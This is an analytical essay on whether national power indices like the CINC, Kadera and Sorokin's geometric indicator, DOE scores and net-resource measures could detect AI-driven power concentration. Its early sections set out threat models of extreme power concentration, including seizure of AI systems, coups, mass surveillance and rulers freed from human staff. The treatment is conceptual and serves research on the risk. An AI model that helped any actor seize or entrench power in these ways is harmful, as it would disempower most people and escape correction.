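# Measuring AI-driven concentration of power: lessons from indices of national capability

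## What power is and how an index measures it

Measuring national power means putting numbers on what states can achieve, usually to compare them or track their rise and decline. Political scientists have tried to do this for decades, most often by adding up material resources. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), for example, averages a state's shares of six world totals. If artificial intelligence (AI) is moving power into fewer hands, a good measure should show it. Whether any existing measure could do so depends on what power is and how an index combines many figures into one.

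### Power, its use and its sources

Discussions of power usually start with the German sociologist Max Weber, who defined it in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922) as the probability that one party to a social relationship can carry out "his own will despite resistance", whatever that probability rests on. This definition is very broad because it includes power from any source, such as money, an office, an army or personal charm. Weber found it too broad for precise work and preferred to study a narrower probability, that a given group of people will obey a given command.

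The American political scientist Robert Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), turned the probability into a subtraction. A has power over B, on Dahl's account, to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. Someone who stands on a street corner and "commands" drivers to keep to the right has no power over them, since they would keep right anyway. A police officer who diverts the traffic has some. Dahl's formula for the amount of power is

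M = p₁ − p₂

where p₁ is the probability that B does the thing if A acts, and p₂ the probability that B does it if A does not. Suppose the US Senate would vote for a tax increase with probability 0.4 after a televised appeal by the president, and with probability 0.1 without one. The president's power over the Senate in this matter, by this means, is 0.3. At zero, A makes no difference.

Weber and Dahl both treat power as a matter of probability, so an actor can have it without winning every time. The political theorist Peter Morriss likewise wrote that the word "power" "always refers to a capacity to do things" (quoted in Kitchen, *Methods of National Power Analysis*, 2026). *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026) adapts Weber's definition into one that suits countries, companies and governments alike. It defines power as an actor's capacity to secure the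 outcomes it favors, including against resistance.

Treating power as a capacity rules out two common mistakes. One, which the international relations scholar Kitchen calls the exercise fallacy, is to confuse power with its successful use. The United States failed to achieve its aims in Vietnam, so an analyst who counted only victories would have to conclude that it was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, which few people would accept.

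The vehicle fallacy is to confuse power with capabilities, the resources that can help to produce it, such as soldiers, money and computer chips. Kitchen compares capabilities to a bottle of whiskey on a shelf. It can make someone drunk only if they drink it, and the effect then depends on the drinker and the people they are with. Dahl had earlier made much the same distinction. In his account, the "base" of a president's power over a senator includes patronage and the veto, but it has no effect until the president uses it to threaten or promise something.

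Dahl's subtraction measures power itself, but it requires knowing what B would have done if A had not intervened, and Dahl conceded that this is often impossible to observe. Nobody has such observations for a whole country, which acts on many others over many issues. Index makers therefore count capabilities instead, and always risk the vehicle fallacy of mistaking resources for power. They can reduce this risk, but not remove it, by comparing each resource with what others hold, because a sum of money large enough to dominate a village council is negligible in a national election. As Dahl put it, comparing two actors' resources compares their power only to the extent that it lets us infer what responses they can get.

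Dahl also identified a problem that every composite index faces, which is how to compare different kinds of power. For example, a lecturer can almost certainly make ten students attend an examination on a Friday afternoon, while the New Haven police can stop about half the students who park near the lecturer's office from overstaying the time limit. The two cases differ in what the powerful actor can demand, how many people respond and how far the probabilities move, and Dahl found no valid way to put these on a single scale. A ranking of national power requires a comparison of this kind for every pair of states on the list.

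### Whose power is concentrating

Concentration is the degree to which a few actors hold a total that could be spread over many. Measuring it requires first deciding which actors to count, because "AI concentrates power" can refer to three different distributions. The first is among countries, as when the United States or China gains a lead over all other countries. The second is between companies and states, as when an AI developer can resist or dictate to a government. The third is within a single state, where a leader, officials, firms and citizens all have some power and could come to hold very unequal amounts of it.

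These distributions can move in opposite directions. If ten countries each had a tenth of the world's AI chips, a measure that compares countries would show perfect equality. It would show the same result even if a single ministry or firm in each country took control of all that country's chips. Most traditional measures of power treat the state as one actor, so they can't detect this kind of concentration.

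Stead and Hobbs define extreme AI-driven power concentration as a scenario in which AI lets one actor or a small group gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and in which the resulting order sustains itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. They intend the definition to cover the worst outcomes rather than every shift in power. This power may be economic, political, military, or control over what people know and believe.

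Acquisition, disempowerment and entrenchment are the three parts of the definition, and all must hold. An actor can acquire power through unequal access to the best AI models or to the hardware that runs them, or by combining AI with something it already has, such as a security service. Acquisition can be gradual, very fast if AI systems begin to improve themselves in one laboratory, or almost instantaneous if someone steals or seizes control of existing systems. Disempowerment means that the actor uses this power at others' expense, for instance through a coup, mass surveillance, the loss of labor income or military dominance. Entrenchment means that the usual ways of undoing such an order stop working, because rivals no longer catch up and leaders no longer depend on generals and officials who might desert them.

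A table of resources bears mostly on the acquisition of power. If one company's share of the world's AI chips doubles, that is some evidence of who is gaining the means of power. It does not show whether the company uses those chips against anyone, or whether the change could be reversed ten years later. Even a very high share therefore does not establish extreme concentration of power as Stead and Hobbs define it. They report that Nvidia took 83 percent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, which is a striking concentration of sales but does not by itself meet their definition.

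AI could concentrate power in a few countries or spread it among more. The Council on Foreign Relations scholar Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power* (2026), calls the AI world bipolar. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had 15 percent. Segal worries that the countries behind may never catch up if development keeps demanding enormous amounts of capital and energy, and if advanced models speed up the making of their successors. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argued nearly the opposite in 2026. It expects the spread of AI products with both civilian and military uses to help smaller countries and developers, and to make it harder for one or two actors to dominate the industry. Both arguments are plausible, so a measure is of little use unless it can show power either concentrating or spreading.

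The case that power is shifting from states to companies rests on who pays for AI and who understands it. Segal compares about $3.3 billion of US federal spending on nondefense AI research in fiscal 2025 with more than $109 billion of American private investment in AI in 2024, roughly 33 times as much. The leading developers also know their systems better than regulators do, and could cut off weaker states in a dispute over tax or content rules. But treating the spending ratio as a ratio of power would be the vehicle fallacy, which mistakes resources for power. When Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Only a government can do that, and its ability to do so doesn't depend on how its research budget compares with the company's.

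Within a state, the argument rests on Weber's observation that ruling a large number of people normally requires a staff to carry out commands. AI that did the staff's work would make a ruler less reliant on human cooperation. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, describes an outcome in which most people have no meaningful say in the decisions that shape their lives. The post announcing the profile, *New 80k problem profile: extreme power concentration*, attributes this outcome to automation, which lowers the value of human labor and lets small groups command large AI workforces.

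### From many figures to one

A composite index combines several indicators, called its components, into one number according to a rule. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) divides the work into ten stages, from theory to presentation, but four decisions affect the score most: choosing the components, scaling them, weighting them and combining them. An example with two invented countries shows how much the score depends on each decision.

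An index maker first has to choose what to measure. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* warns that settling the concept and its indicators may take up to two-thirds of the total time spent building an index. Suppose the index maker chooses soldiers and AI chips. Country A has 900,000 soldiers and 200,000 chips, and Country B has 300,000 soldiers and 800,000 chips.

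Soldiers and chips are counted in different units, so an index needs to put them on a common scale before adding them. It can convert each figure to a share of the world total, which gives A 75 percent of the soldiers and 20 percent of the chips, and B 25 percent and 80 percent. Another popular method, min-max scaling, subtracts the lowest value from each figure, divides by the range and multiplies by 100, so that the best performer gets 100 and the worst gets 0. With only two countries, these scores don't reflect the size of the gap between them. A scores 100 for soldiers and 0 for chips, and B scores the reverse, even if B has only one more chip than A.

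Weights decide how much each component counts. The OECD handbook describes them as "essentially value judgements". Most indices use equal weights, which is also a choice, and according to the handbook one that may disguise the lack of any empirical basis for it. The last step is to combine the components, usually with a plain average. A geometric average, which for two components is the square root of their product, gives a lower score to countries that are strong on one component and weak on another. If an index averaged shares of the world's soldiers and chips, a state with all the soldiers and no chips would score 50 on a plain average and 0 on a geometric one.

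| Scaling | Weights (soldiers / chips) | Combination | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World shares | 50 / 50 | Plain average | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| World shares | 60 / 40 | Plain average | 53.0 | 47.0 |
| Min-max | 50 / 50 | Plain average | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| World shares | 50 / 50 | Geometric average | 38.7 | 44.7 |

The same four raw figures can put A ahead, B ahead or the two level. The table also implies an exchange rate between soldiers and chips. With shares and equal weights, moving 12,000 soldiers from one country to the other changes the scores as much as moving 10,000 chips, because each amount is 1 percent of its world total. This exchange rate depends only on the size of the totals, not on anything known about war or diplomacy.

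Kitchen takes this as a reason to give up on a single figure for national power. Different kinds of capability have no common unit and rarely convert into one another, so the weights are arbitrary. Gross domestic product (GDP) also adds up unlike things, but it can use market prices, and power has no prices. The OECD handbook accepts that no objective method of weighting exists, but it only asks index makers to state their choices and test how far the results depend on them. That seems a fair standard, and the invented index fails it because changing the weights by ten percentage points reverses the ranking. A reader would learn more from the two shares than from any of the totals.

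### When to trust the number

Many components are proxies, measurable things that stand in for something nobody can measure directly. Military spending is a common proxy for military strength. Kitchen points out that cost overruns, veterans' pensions and corrupt procurement all raise spending without adding strength, while a year's spending leaves out weapons bought earlier. GDP is also an imperfect proxy, because it can change when only the method of estimating it has changed. When Nigeria's statisticians revised the basis of their estimates in 2014, the country's reported GDP immediately rose by 89 percent. That revision alone would have almost doubled Nigeria's score under several national power formulas.

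The Nigerian case concerns validity, which is whether a number measures what it is supposed to measure. Reliability is whether others measuring the same thing would get the same number. *Scale reliability and validity*, a textbook chapter on social science methods, illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale that always reads ten pounds too low, which is reliable because it is consistent but not valid because the weight is wrong. An index that applies a fixed formula to published statistics can have the same flaw. Anyone can reproduce its total exactly, but that does not show that it measures power. Reliability becomes the harder problem when someone has to estimate or judge, for example in counting chips that a government keeps secret or rating the competence of a civil service. The simplest check is to have two people rate the same cases separately. If they agree on 75 out of 100,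 the chapter puts the reliability at 0.75.

Validity is harder to establish. An analyst can check whether the measure agrees with other measures of the same thing, or whether it predicts outcomes that power ought to influence, such as who wins disputes. But measures can agree simply because large countries have more of nearly everything. The European Commission guide treats a strong correlation with population or GDP as a possible sign of bias, and an index of power that failed this check might be little more than an index of size. A measure can also become less valid over time. Steel output may be a good indicator of military potential in an age of battleships but a much weaker one in an age of software, even though the statistics are just as accurate.

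These requirements mean that a measure of AI-driven concentration of power should change when AI causes a shift in power, but not when power has not shifted or has shifted for some other reason.

The two invented countries show how a measure can do badly on both. If B triples its stock of chips to 2.4 million and nothing else changes, its share of chips rises from 80 to 92.3 percent, and its score, using shares and equal weights, rises from 52.5 to 58.7. If the index had used steel instead of chips, the score would have stayed the same, but that would not have been evidence that power was steady. Now suppose that, from the same starting point, A cuts its army from 900,000 to 300,000 to save money. B's share of soldiers doubles to 50 percent and its score rises to 65, more than twice the increase that the chips produced, with no AI involved. Before crediting AI with a rise in such a score,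 anyone using the index has to find out which component changed and why.

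## Adding up national resources: the CINC and its relatives

The invented index of soldiers and chips averaged each country's shares of two world totals. The CINC does the same with six totals, for every state since 1816. It is the most widely used indicator of national capability, according to the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*. Most of its faults would carry over to an index that added AI to the list of resources.

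### A measure for studying war

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced the index in 1972, in *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War, 1820–1965*. They were members of the Correlates of War project, which Singer had founded at the University of Michigan to study war statistically. The project says it has promoted cumulative science in international relations through clear definitions and data that let other scholars repeat its work. The 1972 study examined whether major powers fought more when a few of them held most of the capabilities or when several had similar amounts. The researchers needed figures that meant roughly the same thing in 1820 as in 1965, and few statistics go back that far.

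Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* is an example of the research that the data made possible. It separates the distribution of capabilities among the major powers from the clustering of their alliances, which scholars had lumped together as bipolarity. Wayman found that between 1816 and 1965, wars tended to be smaller when capabilities were concentrated, and war was more likely when alliances were divided into two camps. Because a study like this depends on the pattern across all the major powers over many decades, it can tolerate some error in any one country's score for any one year.

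The project later extended the data from the major powers to all states. Version 7.0 covers 1816 to 2022 and was released on February 25, 2026, according to Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026). It is the last version from Michael Greig and Andrew Enterline, who have maintained the data for years. The political scientist John Chin takes over with version 8, according to the Correlates of War Project's *(NMC) Data v7 Available, New Data Host*.

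### Six shares and an average

In *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation*, Greig and Enterline (2017) treat material capabilities as only one source of power and divide them into three dimensions, each with two components.

| Dimension | Component | What the project counts |
|---|---|---|
| Military | Military expenditure | Current British pounds to 1913, current US dollars from 1914 |
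| Military | Military personnel | Regular forces ready for combat on January 1, without reserves |
| Industrial | Iron and steel production | Tons produced |
| Industrial | Primary energy consumption | Tons of coal equivalent |
| Demographic | Total population | All inhabitants |
| Demographic | Urban population | People in cities of at least 100,000, or 300,000 from 2002 |

The score is the average of a state's shares of the six world totals in a given year:

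CINC = (s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + s₄ + s₅ + s₆) / 6

where each s is the state's share of one total. In the codebook's example, a state with shares of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076 has a score of 0.186 divided by 6, or 0.031. A score of 1 would belong to a state that had all the world's people, soldiers, steel and so on. The highest scores on record belong to the United States in 1945, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a documentation page for users of the data.

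Russia's score for 2000 shows the formula at work on a real country, because version 3.0 of the data contained a typing error. It gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers instead of 1.004 million. When the project corrected that one value, Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05. Only one of the six shares had changed, so that share must have fallen by about six times 0.06, or 36 percentage points. The numbers fit if the world had about 23 million soldiers. Russia's true share was then about 0.04, and with the error it was 15.2 million out of 37 million, or 0.41. Its other five shares must add up to about 0.26, which gives a corrected score of

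(0.04 + 0.26) / 6 = 0.05

These figures are rough because the project reports the two scores to only two decimal places. The error also inflated the world total, which lowered every other state's share. A country with 10 percent of the world's soldiers would have appeared to have about 6 percent.

The project leaves out location because the effect of an island or a mountain border depends on who the opponent is. It also leaves out effective institutions, a legitimate regime and competent officials. Greig and Enterline accept that these contribute to national power, but regard them as affecting how efficiently a state uses its capabilities, not as capabilities themselves. If a government suddenly became much better at making decisions, its country's CINC score would therefore stay the same.

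The coding rules also exclude reserves from the count of military personnel, and they exclude quasi-military forces even in Costa Rica and Switzerland, which had no other forces. Because the project counts troops on January 1, it misses a mobilization that begins in February and ends in December.

Missing figures can also distort a state's score, because the project averages the remaining components when one is missing. If the state in the codebook's example had withheld the component in which its share was only 0.01, its score would have risen from 0.031 to 0.035. About 83 percent of the observations in version 5.0 had all six components. Military expenditure is the figure most often missing, and governments sometimes have good reasons to hide it.

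### Sixty-nine formulas

The CINC is one of many attempts to measure national power. Höhn (2011), in *Geopolitics and the Measurement of National Power*, collected 69 formulas that combine several variables into a single figure. The earliest dates from 1741, and the rest appeared between 1936 and 2010. Americans designed 37 percent of the formulas and Chinese authors 16 percent. The number of variables per formula ranges from 2 to 236, and the average has risen from 13 before the internet to 28 since.

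Höhn classified the weights in 73 percent of the formulas (about 50 of 69) as arbitrary, meaning that the designers simply chose them. Another 17 percent derive their weights entirely from mathematical or statistical procedures, and 10 percent use surveys of how people perceive power.

Adding variables also makes an index less sensitive to each of them. With equal weights, each variable counts for 7.7 percent of the score in an index of 13 variables and 3.6 percent in an index of 28. In an index of 236, it would count for 0.4 percent, and a country could double its share of an important new resource with almost no effect on its score.

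Three designs show how far apart the choices can be. Ray Cline, a former deputy director for intelligence at the CIA, published this formula in 1975:

Perceived power = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

C stands for "critical mass", meaning population and territory, E for economic capability and M for military capability. S is strategic purpose and W is the will to pursue it, and both are matters of judgment. Because Cline multiplied resources by purpose and will, a country with 300 points for resources and 0.5 for purpose and will has a power of 150, the same as a country with 150 points and 1.0. Unlike the CINC, the formula allows for the possibility that a rich country will not use its resources, but it also means that the analyst's opinion of a government can halve or double the result.

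Chinese strategists have used the concept of Comprehensive National Power (CNP) since the 1980s. It typically covers science and technology, the quality of government, diplomacy and national cohesion as well as the economy and the armed forces. CNP is a family of indices with no agreed formula. Höhn lists three separate Chinese designs, one by Ding from 1987 and two from 1989, by Huang and by Yu and Wang, along with a Japanese one from 1987. The breadth is attractive because few people think power consists only of steel and soldiers. But someone has to put a number on cohesion or diplomatic skill, and two careful people may well choose different numbers.

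The Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney, publishes the weights it uses to rank countries in its Asia Power Index. Resources make up 55 percent of the score, with economic capability and military capability at 17.5 percent each and resilience and future resources at 10 percent each. Influence makes up the other 45 percent, with economic relationships at 15 percent and defense networks, diplomatic influence and cultural influence at 10 percent each. The CINC gives influence no weight. A country that gained a great many chips but no new partners would rise only on the resource side of the Lowy index, and only if one of the index's indicators counted chips. Publishing the weights is useful because a reader who disagrees with them can see exactly what to change, but it does not explain why economic relationships should matter one and a half times as much as defense networks.

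### Weights, steel and people

The CINC avoids this kind of fine distinction by weighting its components equally, so a state gains the same amount from having 6 percent of the world's steel production as from having 6 percent of the world's population, which is nearly half a billion people. As in the invented index, no theory supports treating the two as equivalent. The components also overlap, so a large industrial country gets credit more than once for much the same thing. City dwellers count in both the urban and the total population, and steelmaking counts again through the large amount of energy it uses.

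The formula also counts units equally within each component, so a soldier with a rifle counts as much as one with a fighter aircraft, and a ton of steel counts the same whatever its quality. Greig and Enterline admit that the assumption of equal contributions is "sometimes questionable", but write that weighting nations differently would have raised questions the project was not ready to address.

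Iron and steel still count for a sixth of the score, although they indicate less about military potential than they did in the age of battleships. The United States Geological Survey reports that China made 54 percent of the world's raw steel in 2022. Divided by six, that share adds about 0.09 to China's score, which is more than India's entire score of 0.073 in 2007, when India ranked third in the world. Iron and steel production is zero in 56 percent of the observations from 1816 to 2001, so this component can't distinguish between states that produced none.

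Replacing an outdated component keeps the meaning of an index stable, but it can break the continuity of the numbers. The project has already switched from iron to steel, and according to the codebook, such a change can cause an artificial jump in the series. The higher threshold for urban population in 2002 is another likely source of jumps. Keeping an old component avoids these jumps but lets the meaning of the numbers change. Continuity matters a lot for a study that runs from 1816 to the present, but much less for someone who wants to know what has happened since 2022.

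All six components are gross totals, which favors populous states. China ranks first on the CINC in every year from 1999 to 2016. In 2007 it scored 0.199 and the United States 0.142, although the American economy was then about four times as large at market exchange rates. India's share of the world's population, roughly 17.5 percent, added 0.029 to its score that year, more than Germany's entire score of 0.024. North Korea scored 0.013, which was higher than Canada's score and more than three times Israel's.

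A large population supplies soldiers, workers and taxes, so an index of national capability should include it. But people also need food, housing, schools and police, and the CINC doesn't subtract the cost of providing them. Measures of net resources, which count what a country has left to use abroad after such costs, rank countries differently.

### When somebody else's growth changes the score

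The CINC can also distort the apparent balance between two states when the group around them changes, as Kadera and Sorokin (2004) proved in *Measuring national power*. In an invented example, country A has a population of 50 and makes 10 units of steel, while country B has the same population and makes 90 units. If the group contains only these two, A has half the people and a tenth of the steel, so its average share is 0.30 and B's is 0.70. A therefore has 0.43 times the capability of B.

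Now country C joins the group with a population of 100 and 900 units of steel. The totals rise to 200 people and 1,000 units of steel. A's shares become 0.25 and 0.01, and B's become 0.25 and 0.09. Their averages are now 0.13 and 0.17, so the ratio of A's average to B's has risen from 0.43 to 0.76, even though neither country's population or steel has changed.

| Averaging of shares | A, before C | B, before C | Ratio | A, after C | B, after C | Ratio |
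|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain (arithmetic) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.76 |
| Geometric | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.33 |

This happened because C's arrival changed the relative weight of people and steel, which depends on their totals. Before C arrived, both totals were 100, so one unit of steel counted as much as one person. Afterward, it took five units of steel to match one person. B's advantage over A was entirely in steel, so most of that advantage disappeared.

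Kadera and Sorokin recommend an alternative, the Geometric Indicator of National Capabilities, which uses a geometric mean of the shares. With two components, write a₁ and a₂ for A's amounts, b₁ and b₂ for B's, and T₁ and T₂ for the totals. The ratio of A's score to B's is then

√(a₁a₂ / T₁T₂) / √(b₁b₂ / T₁T₂) = √(a₁a₂ / b₁b₂)

The totals cancel, so changes in C cannot affect the comparison. In the example, the ratio is the square root of 500/4,500, or 0.33, with or without C. A plain average divides each amount by its own total before adding, so the totals do not cancel.

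How much this matters depends on which states join. Most new states have been too small to change the totals much, but China is the main exception. It entered the data in 1860 with a score of 0.174, and together with one other new member it reduced the combined score of the 44 existing states by about a fifth. Because China had a large population but relatively little industry, its entry cut the other states' population shares much more than their steel shares.

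The fault is more serious for studies that compare pairs of major powers, because the group is small and one new member can have a large effect. Kadera and Sorokin tested the CINC on the major powers using power transition theory, which links war to moments when a challenger overtakes a leading state. They found that the index showed some transitions that had not happened, hid some that had, and changed the timing and size of others. It also produced false relationships between transitions and conflict.

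Geometric averaging also has drawbacks. It gives a score of zero to any state that lacks one component, which is a serious problem because more than half of the observations have zero steel. Anyone who applies the method to all states has to decide how to handle these zeros. The scores no longer add up to 1, so they can't serve directly as shares of world capability. Finally, the method treats proportional growth the same from any starting point, so going from 10 chips to 40 raises a country's score by the same proportion as going from 1 million to 4 million.

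The geometric version seems clearly better for comparing two countries that both have some of every resource. The choice is less obvious for a ranking that includes small states, or for a newly invented resource that most countries lack.

### Can any total be right?

Geometric averaging fixes one fault in the arithmetic, but it does not justify combining soldiers, steel and people in one number. Kitchen's objection that they have no common unit still stands. He allows that if all international politics concerned a single issue, an analyst could weight each capability by its effect on that issue. In reality, a navy, a currency and a research university help with different problems. Kitchen calls it a category mistake to use the CINC as a forward-looking measure of a state's ability to impose its will. He adds that scholars have partly validated such indices with a "smell test", checking whether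 the rankings look right to them. An index that passes this test because it agrees with experts is of little use for correcting their views.

Kitchen would instead have analysts divide power into domains according to the behavior a state wants to affect. Within each domain, they would ask how a resource is supposed to produce results and what kind of advantage matters, which could be the size of a lead, simply being first, or a position in a network. The United States has great financial power because payments around the world depend on the dollar and on institutions it regulates. Its share of world output would barely reflect this. Kitchen recommends war games and other simulations to test whether such an advantage would change another government's behavior.

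A single score can also become a target. During the Vietnam War, the US Department of Defense under Robert McNamara used body counts and kill ratios as key measures of performance, which had perverse effects on military behavior. Kitchen fears something similar if governments start choosing policies to improve their country's ranking. A government that wanted a better CINC score could, for instance, subsidize unneeded steel production.

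This argument is strong against totals that combine different domains, but much weaker against totals within a single domain. Kitchen himself accepts that aggregation has worked best for economic, financial and technological resources, where the parts are fairly alike or have a price. Two chips that can run the same AI model are far easier to add together than a chip and a soldier. An index of AI resources could therefore be reasonable even if an index of national power is not, as long as nobody treats it as a measure of national power.

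The CINC's defenders have a good answer to some of these criticisms. Greig and Enterline write that the project aimed to capture the scholarly consensus on the main components of general capabilities, not to build the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crises or war. They say evidence is mounting that the two differ in important ways, a question later examined in tests against wars and disputes. The purpose was to study the causes of war over a very long period, not to rank states for policy in a particular year. Kitchen concedes part of this, since he regards aggregate power as a useful baseline for building theories.

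The reply excuses the old-fashioned components and the bias toward population more than it excuses the comparison-group fault. Someone who studies two centuries of war needs comparable figures, and steel production provides them for most of that time. Population also mattered a great deal to the mass armies of the period. But Kadera and Sorokin found errors in the same kind of research that scholars use the index for, so its original purpose does not excuse the comparison-group fault. The reply also does not help anyone who wants to track AI, because they need to measure only a few recent years.

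### When a resource grows several-fold

Some of these faults matter more than others when a new resource grows several-fold in a few years. The bias toward populous states is large, but populations change slowly, so it distorts the level of a score much more than its change from year to year. The bias is therefore a smaller problem for measuring whether AI has shifted capability since last year than for judging which country is strongest.

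For measuring AI-driven power, the CINC's main limitation is the age of its components. If a country multiplied its stock of AI chips by ten, its score would reflect only side effects, such as the electricity used to run the chips or military spending on AI. Even these would have little influence, since a rise of 3 percentage points in a country's share of world energy consumption would raise its score by only half a point.

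Adding the resource as a new component makes the comparison-group fault urgent, because rapid growth in an existing member can cause the same distortion as a new country joining. Suppose A has 60 million people and 30,000 chips, B has 40 million people and 70,000 chips, and C has 100 million people and 100,000 chips. With plain averages of shares, A scores 0.225 and B scores 0.275. If C then expands its stock to 400,000 chips and A and B stay the same, A scores 0.18 and B scores 0.17. A has overtaken B only because C bought more chips, and an analyst might wrongly report that AI had weakened B relative to A. With geometric means, A's score is 0.80 times B's both before and after C's expansion.

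Shares also don't measure overall growth, even with geometric averaging. If A, B and C all quadrupled their stocks, every share and every score would stay the same. That is correct if only relative amounts matter, as they may between two armies, but not if larger stocks let governments or companies do things that none of them could do before, such as replacing most of an office staff with AI. Fixed weights add to the problem, because a resource that was unimportant one year and essential five years later would count for the same fraction of the score in both years. Raising its weight in between would change the scores even if nobody's holdings had changed, so an index maker would have to publish scores with both the old and new weights.

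Timing also matters more for measuring AI than for studying two centuries of national power. If a stock quadruples over a year, a count on January 1 captures only a quarter of what exists on December 31. The CINC's publication schedule adds a much longer delay. Version 7.0 appeared in February 2026 with data that end in 2022, the year OpenAI released ChatGPT. A resource that doubled every year would have grown eightfold in the three years after the data end.

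## Testing power measures against wars and disputes

The most direct way to test a measure of national power is to compare it with the results of past contests, because a measure can be calculated correctly and still be a poor guide to what states can achieve. An analyst lists wars or disputes, calculates each side's score just before the fighting, and counts how often the side with the higher score won. A coin toss would pick the winner about half the time, so a useful measure has to do clearly better.

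Luck and strategy may decide a single war, but their effects should partly cancel out over many contests. Because this test judges power by victories across many contests, it differs from the exercise fallacy, which confuses power with its successful use, although the two look similar.

### The same data, a better formula

The standard measure of relative military power is the capability ratio, which divides one state's CINC score by the sum of both states' scores. In 2007 the United States scored 0.142 and China 0.199, so the American ratio was

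0.142 / (0.142 + 0.199) = 0.42

which made the United States the weaker of the two. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, tested how well this ratio predicts the outcomes of militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. They found it barely better than random guessing.

Disputes are far more common than wars, so they provide a larger sample, but most end without a clear winner. If 80 of 100 disputes ended in stalemate, someone who predicted a stalemate every time would be right 80 percent of the time without knowing anything about the states involved. A measure of power should therefore be judged only by how much it improves on the accuracy of such a guess.

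Carroll and Kenkel then used the same data to build a replacement, the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score. According to their *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, they filled gaps in the data with several sets of estimates, trained machine-learning models on the results, and combined the models' predictions. The models use the CINC's components as separate predictors, so they can learn from past disputes how much each one matters. *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter on conflict research, describes the score for country A's power over country B as the probability that A would win if the two fought.

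The DOE score was roughly ten times better than the capability ratio at predicting how disputes ended. Both use the same underlying data, so much of the ratio's weakness must come from its formula. The DOE score's improvement over a plain guess can still be modest. If the capability ratio removed 1 percent of the error in that guess, a score ten times better would remove only 10 percent.

Flexible models can also memorize the cases they learn from. Cranmer and Desmarais (2016), who use conflict between states as their main example, therefore recommend checking a model's predictions against data not used to fit it. Carroll and Kenkel did this when they replaced the standard measure with DOE scores in 18 published analyses, on subjects as varied as river treaties and the laws of war. The DOE scores usually improved the fit, both on the data used for fitting and on data held back.

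A better measure can also overturn a finding. In 2008, Reed and colleagues studied how the risk of conflict depends on a state's power and the benefits it gets from the existing order. Carroll and Kenkel repeated the analysis with DOE scores and, contrary to the original conclusions, found that the risk is always highest when the state with the fewest benefits has most of the power.

### What remains after feeding the population

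The DOE score keeps the CINC's components and changes how they combine. The political scientist Michael Beckley argued in *The Power of Nations* (2018) that the components themselves mislead, because they are gross totals that ignore the cost of feeding, policing and protecting a population. To measure net resources instead, Beckley proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per person. If Y is a country's output and P its population, the score is

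Y × (Y / P) = Y² / P

The formula uses GDP per person as a proxy for how much of its output a country can spare and how efficiently it uses its resources, without subtracting anything. It also implies a fixed trade-off between population and output, since a country with four times the population of another needs twice the output to get the same score.

Beckley tested the measure on long rivalries, such as the one between Britain and China after 1839, in which a smaller and richer country repeatedly defeated a much more populous one. In data on wars and disputes involving great powers over 200 years, Beckley found that net measures predicted the outcomes better than gross ones. Beckley also reran studies from leading journals with the net measure, which improved the fit in most of them. This last result is weaker than Carroll and Kenkel's, because Beckley measured the fit only on the data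 used to fit the models.

Anders, Markowitz and Fariss (2020), in *Bread Before Guns or Butter*, made the deduction explicit with a measure called surplus domestic product (SDP). It subtracts from GDP the cost of keeping the population alive at a bare minimum. Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, give this cost as $3 times the population, which makes sense only as $3 a day, or $1,095 a year:

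SDP = Y − (1,095 × P)

Two hypothetical countries show how much the measures differ. One has a billion people and a GDP of $2 trillion, or $2,000 per person, while the other has 50 million people and a GDP of $1.5 trillion, or $30,000 per person.

| Measure | Populous country | Rich country | Rich country's score relative to populous country's |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $2.0 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 0.75 |
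| SDP | $0.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 1.6 |
| GDP × GDP per person | 4 quadrillion | 45 quadrillion | 11 |

Both corrections put the rich country ahead, but by very different margins. SDP deducts only subsistence, so it ignores the cost of police, schools and pensions. Beckley's measure is supposed to cover those as well, but without estimating what any of them cost.

Fisunoglu and colleagues compared several measures for the United States, China, India and the Soviet Union or Russia since 1980. The CINC shows China overtaking the United States in 1995, which they regard as plainly wrong. GDP adjusted for price differences shows this happening around 2015. SDP gives the same ranking and similar timing, but shows slower growth for India. This similarity is expected because the subsistence deduction is only about 5 percent of GDP for a country that produces $20,000 per person. The comparison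 relies on what experts already believe about these countries, so it is closer to Kitchen's "smell test" than to a test against outcomes.

Fisunoglu and colleagues also question the idea that poor societies can't mobilize their people effectively. North Vietnam defeated South Vietnam despite being far poorer. Subtracting subsistence costs may show what a government could spend on weapons, but not how much hardship people will accept during a war.

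### When machines produce the growth

Because Beckley's formula squares output, it is very sensitive to growth. If a country's output doubles and its population stays the same, the score becomes

(2Y)² / P = 4 × (Y² / P)

so it quadruples. SDP responds less. In the example, it would slightly more than triple for the populous country, from $0.905 trillion to $2.905 trillion, and slightly more than double for the rich one, from $1.445 trillion to $2.945 trillion.

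Counting correctly predicted winners can't show which of these increases is right, because the count depends only on which country in each pair scores higher. The square root of Beckley's score, Y / √P, puts every pair of countries in the same order, so it would pick the same winner in every war. But if output doubles and population stays the same, Beckley's score quadruples while its square root only doubles. The record of wars can therefore support how Beckley weighs output against population, but not the claim that a country whose output has doubled is four times as powerful.

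Power measures could reasonably give automated growth some extra weight. If machines double a country's output without adding people to feed, nearly all the new output is surplus. This matters most for a poor country, which had little surplus before.

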